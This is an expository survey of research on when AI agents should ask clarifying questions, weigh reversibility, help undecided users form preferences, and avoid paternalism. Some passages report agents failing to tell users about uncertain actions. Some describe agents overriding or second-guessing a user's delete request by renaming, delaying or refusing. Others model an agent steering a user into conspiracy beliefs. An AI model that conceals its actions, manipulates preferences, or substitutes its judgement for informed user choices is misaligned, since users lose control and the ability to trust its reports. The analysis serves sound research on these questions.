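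### What an answer is worth

A question is useful only if some answer to it would change what the agent does. If an agent would compress a set of backups whichever team owned them, it gains nothing by asking who owns them. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this test to programming by asking only questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. It separated necessary from unnecessary questions better than methods that let the model decide whether to ask, which often miss necessary questions. It also did better than a method that asks many unnecessary ones.

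Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a rule for language models. Write V for the expected value of the best action available, given what the agent currently believes. Then

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent finds the question with the highest value and asks it if that value exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Otherwise it acts. A simpler agent might ask whenever its confidence fell below, say, 90%, but that rule ignores what is at stake. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, an agent that is 90% sure should ask before deleting a table and probably shouldn't before renaming a log file.

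The user's confidence affects the calculation because it changes how much the agent should rely on the user's answers. If the agent expects every answer to be right, a "yes" makes the agent certain. If it expects the user to be right only 75% of the time, the same "yes" changes its beliefs much less and may leave the best action unchanged.

### The payments table in numbers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An agent has found that nothing has read from the old payments table for a year, and puts the probability that the user would want it deleted, on reflection, at 0.9. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user would want that and −100 if not. Renaming the table and keeping it for a month before deletion is worth +8 or −4. Leaving it alone is worth 0, and a question costs 1. The expected values are:

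- deleting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- renaming: 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8
- asking a user whose answer is always right, and deleting only after a "yes": 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- asking a user whose answer is right 75% of the time either way: 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 − 1 = 3.25

The agent should therefore ask the reliable user, but rename the table without asking the unreliable one. The unreliable user would mistakenly say "yes" only 2.5% of the time, but each mistake would cause a loss of 100.

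The agent could also ask the unreliable user and then use its own judgement. After a "yes", the chance that the user would want the deletion rises from 90% to 96%, but deletion is better than renaming only above about 98%. After a "no", the chance falls to 75%, and renaming still has the highest expected value. The agent would rename the table in both cases, so asking wouldn't improve its decision and would waste the user's time. A user who said "no" might also be annoyed to see the agent rename the table anyway. Asking would be better than renaming only if the user's answers were right more than about 93% of the time.

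Changing one number can make the user's reliability irrelevant, as the table shows.

| What changes | Delete | Rename | Ask a reliable user | Ask an unreliable user | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 6.8 | 8 | 3.25 | Depends on the user |
| A question costs 3 | −1 | 6.8 | 6 | 1.25 | Rename |
| A wrong deletion costs 5 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 8 | 5.6 | Delete |
| Renaming is impossible | −1 | – | 8 | 3.25 | Ask |

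The penalty for asking a question might be 3 if the user was in a meeting, and the penalty for a wrong deletion might be only 5 if the agent had a tested backup. The last row is like sending an email to every customer, which has no reversible version. The best option is the same for both kinds of user in all three cases, so an agent would gain nothing by working out which kind it had.

Even in the original case, knowing which users are reliable adds little. Suppose half of them are. An agent that can't tell which ones should rename the table for everyone, which is worth 6.8 on average. Perfect knowledge would raise that to 7.4. The gain of 0.6 is smaller than the penalty for asking one question, and real estimates of confidence are far from perfect.

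The example also keeps the agent's belief about the table at 0.9, although a user's doubt could be a reason to lower it. If that belief fell to 0.6, the best options would stay the same. Asking the reliable user would be worth 5 and renaming 3.2, while following the unreliable user's answer would lose 6.5.

### Whether a step can really be undone

Renaming does well in the example because the penalty for a mistake is only 4. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some, such as reading a log, change nothing. Some can be undone exactly. Others can't be undone exactly, but the agent can make up for them, as when a company cancels a wrong invoice with a credit note. The rest, such as sending private records to a stranger, are irreversible.

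It is easy to misjudge whether an action is reversible. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an agent needs more than an undo command before it should be allowed to act by itself. It also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore that state, and a verified recovery method. Restoring the earlier state must not destroy later work, and the action must have no irreversible effects outside the system.

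Renaming a table could fail this test. Suppose a billing program still writes refunds to the payments table and discards any it can't save. If the agent renames the table, the program loses every refund until the old name is restored, and restoring the name won't recover them. In the example, the harm from a mistaken renaming would have to be about 37 instead of 4 before asking the unreliable user became the better choice. The margin is wide, but an agent can't rely on it until it has checked which programs write to the table.

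Agents also need to tell users what they have done. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results. In one version, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. That may be sensible, since mistakes then do less harm. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If users don't know that an agent has renamed a table, they can't ask for it back before the month is over.

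### How often agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who could supply it. The 285 incomplete tasks came from three benchmarks covering tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% to 97% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0% to 50%.

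In tool-use tasks, asking questions raised the share that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts from 42% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 asked fewer questions and improved about as much, from 47% to 78%. A language model that judged the questions flagged quality problems in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any, and unnecessary questions in 38%. The most common fault across all the models was combining several questions in one. The two Gemini models more often failed to ask for information they needed, in 27% and 31% of the runs in which they asked anything.

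Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran 100 sessions of office work with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on the same benchmark. Gulati and colleagues used fewer tasks, and the set-ups differed in other ways, so a single rate is weak evidence of how often a model would ask in someone's own software. The three models, all about a year old, ranked in the same order in both studies.

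In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded less often, 3% of the time compared with 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that asking fewer questions caused the better results.

### When a question comes too late

Gulati and colleagues also measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information in a user message at a fixed point. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. The table shows how often agents solved a task at least once in three attempts when the missing information concerned the goal or the input, such as which file to use.

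| Benchmark and missing information | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office work, goal | 11% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Office work, input | 23% | 25% | 21% | 19% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. They also report that information supplied after the midpoint can be worse than none. These conclusions match the results for tool-use tasks, though the figures for goal information there come from only 18 combinations of task and model. But in code repair, late information about the goal still helped a lot. In office work, the agents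 failed most tasks whatever they were told.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) also supports the general advice to ask early. It had two models build software for a client whose requirements were incomplete. Thirty tasks for one model and 29 for the other succeeded only when the agent asked all its questions before coding, while seven and three, respectively, succeeded only when it could keep asking as it worked. The models in Gulati and colleagues' sessions asked much later. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

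In all of these experiments, the missing information existed from the start. The advice is harder to apply to undecided users, because they are least able to answer a question about the goal early on. An agent could begin with work that is easy to discard, which gives the user something to react to and makes a later answer nearly as useful as an early one.

### Estimating the value of a question

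To apply their rule, Dong and colleagues have a language model supply the probabilities:

1. The model assigns a probability to each goal the user might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each goal would answer, and how each answer would change the probabilities.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and returns to the first step. If not, the agent acts.

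The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with different penalties for asking a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The third step assumes that users have a goal and answer according to it. A developer could relax this assumption by predicting less reliable answers from users who seem unsure. The method would then ask those users fewer questions whenever it had a good reversible option, as in the payments example.

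A similar method did less well in customer service. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted Dong and colleagues' approach so that the agent asked whenever the expected information from asking exceeded a threshold. Compared with letting agents ask freely, this slightly reduced their success and did not reduce the burden on users. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the burden by more than half on average, but reduced success more than the threshold did.

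### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent may be unsure because a task is difficult or because the request is incomplete, but only an incomplete request is a reason to ask the user for clarification. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent score its uncertainty about the request at every step, then choose an action and score its confidence in that action. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask.

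In tests on five models, half of the tasks had missing details. GPT-5.1 asked a question in 48% of the incomplete household tasks when it gave two scores, compared with 26% when it gave only one. The second score made little difference in shopping tasks, where the figures were 11% and 9%. Across the five models, using two scores was usually better than the alternatives at distinguishing incomplete requests from complete ones. But average success over all the tests, including ones without missing details, was 27.0% with two scores and 28.6% with the simplest version. Models seemed to spend effort on scoring that they would otherwise have spent on the task.

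The simulated user in these tests always has a complete goal and reveals all of it in response to any request for clarification. The request score measures only whether the instructions are complete, so it would not detect an undecided user whose wording is clear.

### Rewarding useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask well. CIGAsk, a method that Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, adds two rewards to the usual one for answering correctly. One reward is for questions whose replies help:

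reward ∝ log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. The other reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous query without asking, or for asking about a clear one. It gains nothing extra for answering a clear query directly, so it can't collect easy rewards by never asking.

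The main test used questions about financial tables, such as one that asked for a figure without giving the year. After training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the training, the same model, prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, did so on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Removing either reward from the training made the results worse. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked on only about 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for useful replies, it asked on about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

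CIGAsk also assumes that users know what they meant. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated user with a much smaller model, whose replies matched the intended question in only one of eight cases checked. A model trained with this simulated user asked about just 46% of the ambiguous questions, because unhelpful replies had weakened the reward for asking even good questions. Training on real users who are often undecided might similarly teach an agent to ask less, and the agent could then also ask less when users do know the answer.

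*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for customer-service agents. It raised success by 3.7% and added an average of 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without added questions and 17.8% with a questioner trained on this reward. Rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good instead lowered success to 13.2%. The simulated user is given the goal but reveals details only in reply to a specific question, so the model can't earn rewards with vague ones.

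### Battleship and unreliable answers

One method does allow for wrong answers. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of the game Battleship for two partners. A "captain" has to sink hidden ships with as few shots as possible and may ask up to 15 questions. A "spotter" can see the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The captain's method has four parts:

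1. It keeps a large sample of boards that fit what it has seen so far.
2. It generates up to ten questions with a language model, turns each into a short program, and runs the programs on the sampled boards. It picks the question that should reveal the most.
3. It asks that question if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is greater than the chance of a hit now. Otherwise it shoots.
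4. After an answer, it multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and of each board that disagrees by 0.1, because it assumes that one answer in ten is wrong.

With all four parts, the small model Llama 4 Scout beat human players 82% of the time, up from 8%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of games at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone barely improved its play. It also needed the weighted boards to turn the answers into good shots.

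The error rate limits how much a captain can learn. If a fraction ε of answers is wrong, a yes-or-no answer carries at most

1 + ε log₂ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. That is 1 bit if the answers are never wrong, 0.53 if one in ten is wrong, and 0.19 if one in four is wrong. In the payments example, the unreliable user's reply could therefore carry at most about a fifth as much information as the reliable user's.

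Grand and colleagues used the same error rate throughout, but suggest that a better captain would estimate it for each spotter. This comes close to modelling a user's confidence, and an agent could do something similar by recording how often a user's answers turned out to be right. The comparison is limited, though, because a spotter who misreads the board or the question can find the right answer by looking again, while an undecided user has no answer to look up.

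### The cost to the user

The payments example sets the burden of a question at 1, but the real burden depends on the question and when it is asked. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure it. They count 1 unit for each question, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking, for instance because the agent could look up the answer. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. However, they were reading transcripts, and the questions had not interrupted their own work.

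Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, in customer service. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the agents' success. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of burden as any other model. The simulated users again had definite preferences and gave them when asked.

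Developers can also tell an agent how busy its user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to prevent a failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. Questions improved its progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the executive, so each question helped more, on average, when it asked fewer.

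Frequent questions may also lead people to approve requests without reading them, so an agent that asks about every small change could make its one important question useless. None of these experiments could detect this effect, because their simulated users read every question. In the payments example, suppose a user always answers correctly after reading a question but says "yes" to anything they haven't read. If they skip reading more than about one question in eight, renaming the table becomes better than asking. If they never read the questions, asking and then deleting is worth −2, which is worse than deleting without asking.

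Users who tire of questions might also stop delegating work. Pu and colleagues list lost trust, interruption and delay as drawbacks of asking, but they did not measure any of them. If one more question creates a 1% chance that a user gives up on an agent that would have been worth 200 to them, the expected loss from asking rises by 2. In the payments example, that would be enough to make renaming the best option even for a user whose answers are always right.

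## Helping an undecided person form a view

Users can't answer a question about a preference they haven't formed. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the neutral draft without knowing why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind of tone, and the user isn't sure. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. Several turns later, the user realises they want an essay that is revealing but restrained. The failed drafts helped more than the question because they gave the user something to react to.

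People recognise things more easily than they recall them, and interface designers have long relied on this. *DimSteer* (2026) applies it to writing by showing users adjustable controls for the ways a text could vary. Someone who would never have thought to ask for a less deferential email may see a control for deference and realise that deference was the problem.

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that works in a similar way. Its wants go from broad to specific (an animal, then a pet, then a cat), and it can only state the ones it has already discovered. It discovers a more specific want when the model names it or shows it in a draft, but not when the model asks an open question such as "What type of pet?" Several near misses can also add up to a discovery.

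The researchers then told two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and the share of wants it uncovered rose from 41.0% to 42.4%, averaged over two kinds of writing and a drawing task. Llama-3.1-8B mainly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its share fell from 44.3% to 40.4%. Training Qwen3-8B worked better than instructing it, raising its average to 47.4%. The training rewarded each newly discovered want and penalized long replies. In creative writing, the trained model switched between offering options and developing one of them, while the original model nearly always revised a single draft.

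### Matching the help to what the user lacks

Offering users options is not enough if they don't understand how the options differ. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a model that takes this into account, called COPREF (co-constructed preferences). Each user has a preference state, the set of features they have formed a preference about so far. This set starts small, and a feature is added only when the agent mentions it in a suitable way. COPREF borrows three kinds of feature from economics. The website examples below are invented.

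| Kind of feature | What the user needs | What the agent should do | Example for a new website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | Budget |
| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | Page layout |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Explain | Where to host customer data |

Questions work only for search features, but examples and explanations work for other features too. If an agent asks a first-time client where to host customer data, the client will shrug or guess. If the agent explains that the choice affects which privacy laws apply, the client may turn out to care a lot.

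To test the model, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question about what they wanted, or say they were unsure and ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples, and in 75% after asking for an explanation. People also differed in which features they needed help with. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

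These percentages are probably too high. Any written answer counted as a preference, and people who have just asked for help may feel obliged to give one. The study had no comparison group that simply heard the question again, and nobody checked whether participants still held the preference later.

### Shopping with a user who doesn't know the product

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark, COSHOP, with 100 simulated users for each of its clothes, film and book catalogues. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

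Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with COPREF users. Part of that drop occurs because the agent has to find out the preferences itself. A comparison using GPT-5.2 isolates the rest. The model scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features.

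The highest score in any catalogue was 56%, which GPT-5.2 reached for clothes, but GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average, at 36%. GPT-4.1 mini typically used all five turns and helped users form more preferences, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and put more effort into searching. GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said.

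None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features, although their instructions summarised the theory behind the three kinds of feature. They showed examples, but often described only the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper might not read a description of dozens of features, so an agent would have to choose which ones to mention.

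Users who had a full set of preferences and complete descriptions picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first. An agent therefore has good reason to inform users before deferring to them, and not to choose for them just because they had little to say at first.

COPREF assumes that one suitable message is enough to form a preference and that users never revise a preference once they have it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications. The second may be reasonable within a short session, since Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only 4 of 75 conversations with real people, but that finding doesn't show whether users will still have the same preference a week later.

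The benchmark is also limited because each simulated user has a single correct item from the start. The agent helps the user discover preferences that fit this item, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would talk a real shopper into something else. The benchmark also sorts features by purchase statistics, which produces some odd results, such as treating a book's author as something the agent has to explain to every simulated reader.

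### Preferences that bend or appear partway

*ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark for shopping and travel booking in which a simulated user's preferences behave in four ways. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference in the tasks it completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | How the user behaves | Shopping | Travel |
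|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Reveals it if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Accepts less if the agent has difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Settles for an alternative on learning that the first choice is unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Reveals it only when the agent mentions the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

A runner might learn that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates only when the agent mentions a pair, and then want them. Asking about the runner's preferences beforehand would not have revealed this. Agents score highly on flexible preferences partly because they get some credit even when they don't satisfy them.

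Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in less than 30% of tasks. This is a demanding standard, since users had on average about five preferences in shopping and eleven in travel. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both settings, but its travel results don't quite support that, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when the user's first choice was unavailable than they did on triggered preferences.

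A second set of instructions made the agent say before every step whether it had any doubts to raise about the user's preferences. This changed the overall scores of the GPT and Claude models by less than 0.03. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama 3.1 70B completed 96% of its travel tasks with the ordinary instructions and 23% with the new ones. The new instructions directed the agents' attention to doubts they already had, which is little help with a preference that neither the agent nor the user has thought of.

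An agent that estimates its user's confidence could have the same blind spot. A runner may be entirely sure about the price, size and colour they asked for and still change their order after hearing about the plates. Their request was already tentative under the definition, although nothing in their wording or manner could have shown it.

### Users who simply want the draft

The opposite mistake is to finish the job before the user has thought about it. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, name this after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. They describe three ways in which it can go wrong:

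- **Premature execution:** the agent carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want.
- **False satisfaction:** the user is pleased at the time, but the result doesn't serve their longer-term goals. A student who receives a finished problem set is an example.
- **Anchoring:** an early output narrows what the user goes on to consider.

Jo and colleagues propose matching the help to the user's stage of thought. The agent identifies the kind of task, works out which stage the user has reached, and chooses a suitable form of help. A writer still looking for an angle would get questions or several possible angles, and one with a full outline would get a draft. When the stage is unclear, the agent has to decide whether asking for more context is worth the interruption, and they leave that balance to developers.

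This could be irritating for someone who simply wants the draft. Suppose three people each ask an agent for a short speech for a colleague's leaving party. Asha knows exactly what she wants, Ben would be happy with anything decent, and Carla hasn't decided whether the speech should be funny or sincere. Jo and colleagues suggest measuring premature execution by adding up, over the conversation,

commitment × (1 − clarity) × revision

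where commitment is how firmly the agent settles on one version, clarity is how clear the user is about what they want, and revision is the work that follows. If the agent writes a full draft immediately, its commitment is 1. Carla's clarity might be 0.2, and if she then spends 30 minutes on changes, the score is 24. Asha's score is 0 because her clarity is 1. Ben's is also 0, because he changes nothing.

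The measure therefore gives sensible results for both people who just wanted the draft, but only after any revision is done, and the agent has to decide before then. Jo and colleagues suggest estimating clarity from how specific and how hedged a prompt is, but Ben's and Carla's prompts could score the same on both.

Their measure of anchoring works less well. It scores how closely the final text resembles the agent's early suggestions. Ben, who uses the first draft unchanged, would get the highest possible score even though nothing went wrong. An agent trained to reduce that score would learn to withhold drafts from people like him.

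Jo and colleagues accept that users often prefer quick answers and may not welcome extra steps. Their own evidence is a set of example conversations with two existing systems. One tended to produce polished work too early, while the other delayed it with generic questions. They don't measure how often premature drafts do harm.

In Kim and colleagues' study, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Participants found the ordinary model reliable but generic. Some felt that the version instructed to help them explore "wasted time" before starting. The specially trained version offered suggestions while writing, and 84% of its users rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people in each group, these gaps amount to one person and three people. The comments are more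 useful than the ratings, and they suggest that an agent should begin the work and explore alternatives at the same time. For the speech, it could write one short draft and add a second opening in a different tone. Ben could ignore the second opening, and Carla could use it to decide what she wants.

### When helping becomes steering

The main objection is that an agent that helps someone build a preference also shapes it. If Carla sees a funny opening and a sincere one, she may never consider a speech that is neither. The influence can also be hard to predict. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to influence which of two vehicle paths people said they preferred by rewording the question. In one experiment, a rewording significantly shifted answers in a way the researchers had not intended.

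Undecided users are probably the easiest to steer. In Lee and Daunizeau's snack experiments, the people who were least sure of their ratings changed them the most after choosing. Training could make this worse. Kim and colleagues reward a model for each want it uncovers, and their simulated user can only discover wants it was already disposed to have. Real people can also acquire new wants, so an agent trained with the same reward on real users would earn as much for talking them into a preference as for helping them find one.

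*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. The person's reward function, which gives the value they place on each outcome, can change from step to step, including through the agent's actions. In one example, an agent can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The table shows how much each version of Bob values the agent's actions.

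| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's view as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone is worth 20, while showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, even though he objects at the start and the agent is only trying to satisfy him.

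Other ways of scoring the outcome also have problems. If only Bob's final view counts, the agent should convert him even when there is just one step. If only his initial view counts, the agent leaves the original Bob alone, but if Bob starts as a believer, it works to keep him one. Making the agent plan less far ahead prevents the conversion in this example but doesn't work in general, since clickbait is rewarding immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

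They also give an example with the same numbers but the opposite lesson. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A rule based only on the numbers can't separate the two cases, so an agent also needs to know something about how the change came about.

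### Limits on influence

The most cautious of the eight objectives, called ParetoUD, allows an agent to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The only policy that passes for Bob is leaving him alone. The same is true of Diana, so the rule also forbids the nudge.

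ParetoUD may be less restrictive for an undecided user. Suppose someone doesn't know whether they want long or short weekly reports. Showing them one of each takes a few minutes and would probably leave them better off whichever they came to prefer. Sending only long reports until the user got used to them would fail the test, because a version of the user who preferred short reports would object.

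Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues had also pointed out. Kanwal and Tran see influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose five limits on it:

- The agent should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
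- The agent should change the person's preferences only by a limited amount, and not too quickly.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

One proposal for limiting an agent's influence is to compare the preferences a person would be expected to have after using the agent with those expected under a baseline, add up the differences over time, and cap the total. The baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching agent, it might be a human tutor rather than no change at all, since a pupil whose preferences never changed would have learned very little.

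The limit on factual error could distinguish Bob from Diana if he comes to believe false theories and she learns nothing false. Endorsement in hindsight couldn't distinguish them, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's final preferences, and by then Bob believes the theories. The proposal is still a sketch. It doesn't define how much influence is too much, and an agent would have to infer people's preferences before it could measure any change in them.

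Designers can already take simpler precautions. They can offer options that differ in ways that matter and describe each in similar detail, including its drawbacks. If an agent describes its preferred option in three sentences and the alternative in five words, it has more or less made the choice for the user. Order may matter too, so Saracay and colleagues shuffled the recommendations before their simulated user chose. A developer could do the same with real users and check whether their choices followed the order. Variety is harder to achieve. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found the trained model's options "a bit standardised", and some found them overwhelming, so adding more options won't necessarily help.

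Users should also be able to skip the discussion. Jo and colleagues would let people start at any stage and go back to an earlier one, and would have the interface show which stage the agent thinks they have reached. An agent could go further and treat "just write it" as settling the matter for that task. It shouldn't conclude that the user has a firm view, though, because people also skip discussions when they are busy or don't mind what they get. The reason matters little for a leaving speech, because the user can read it before anyone hears it. If a user skips a discussion about deleting the payments table, the agent can rename the table for now and wait to delete it until they have decided.

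## Second-guessing, paternalism and the right to be taken at one's word

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the payments table and later finds that the agent only renamed it. The user may reasonably object to being second-guessed, even if the renaming saved the refund records, because the agent did something else after judging that they weren't sure. Philosophers have long argued about when it is acceptable to treat an adult this way. They wrote mostly about governments and doctors, but their distinctions apply fairly well to agents.

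### Interfering with people for their own good

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will and defending the interference by claiming that they will be better off or safer from harm.

Much of an agent's caution isn't paternalism, because it protects people other than the user. For example, an agent might hold up a deletion because the finance team needs the refund records. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, accepted interference that prevents harm to others. He rejected interference for the person's own sake: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." If the user is an employee, the database belongs to the employer, which is also a principal and may have its own rules about deletions.

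*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Joel Feinberg's view that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if the state has to intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices.

The usual illustration is Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force until someone could find out whether he knew of the danger. If he knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would have to let him, while a hard paternalist might not. Mill thought an officer could seize the man if the bridge was certain to give way and there was no time to warn him,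 since "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge was only risky, Mill thought the officer should warn the man and let him decide.

The man on the bridge is confident that it is safe, and he is wrong, so an officer who stopped only people who looked unsure would let him cross. Soft paternalism depends on whether people know what they are doing and act voluntarily, and confidence is poor evidence of either. A user who firmly orders the deletion of a table, unaware that a monthly report still reads it, is making the same kind of mistake. Another user might know about every program that reads the table, think about it for a week, and write, "I'm still not sure, but drop it." That choice is informed and voluntary, so a soft paternalist has no grounds to block it. A user's doubt can justify interference only if it suggests that they are missing a fact, or are too exhausted or rushed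 to choose properly.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that a policy of allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. Developers could answer this by making agents' estimates of users' confidence more accurate. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when it benefits the person, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't answer it.

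### Six ways to respond to a tentative request

Suppose a user writes, "Maybe drop the old payments table," and nobody else has a stake in the table. The agent's possible responses vary widely in how much they interfere.

| Response | What the agent does | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Mentions that a monthly report may use the table, and carries out whatever the user then decides | No, because the user stays in control |
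| Ask | Checks whether the user wants the table deleted now | Not usually, if it accepts the answer |
| Delay | Waits a day before deleting | Soft if the wait ends when an informed user confirms, hard if it continues |
| Do part | Renames the table and tells the user | Soft at most, if the user can have the deletion finished at once |
| Substitute | Archives the table instead of deleting it | Soft if the user lacks a crucial fact and is out of reach, hard if they had made an informed choice |
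| Refuse | Declines to delete the table, for the user's own good | Hard if the user's choice is informed and voluntary |

Repetition can change these answers. One warning informs the user, but by the fifth the agent is pressuring them. It is also pressuring them, rather than asking, if it repeats a question until it gets the answer it wants.

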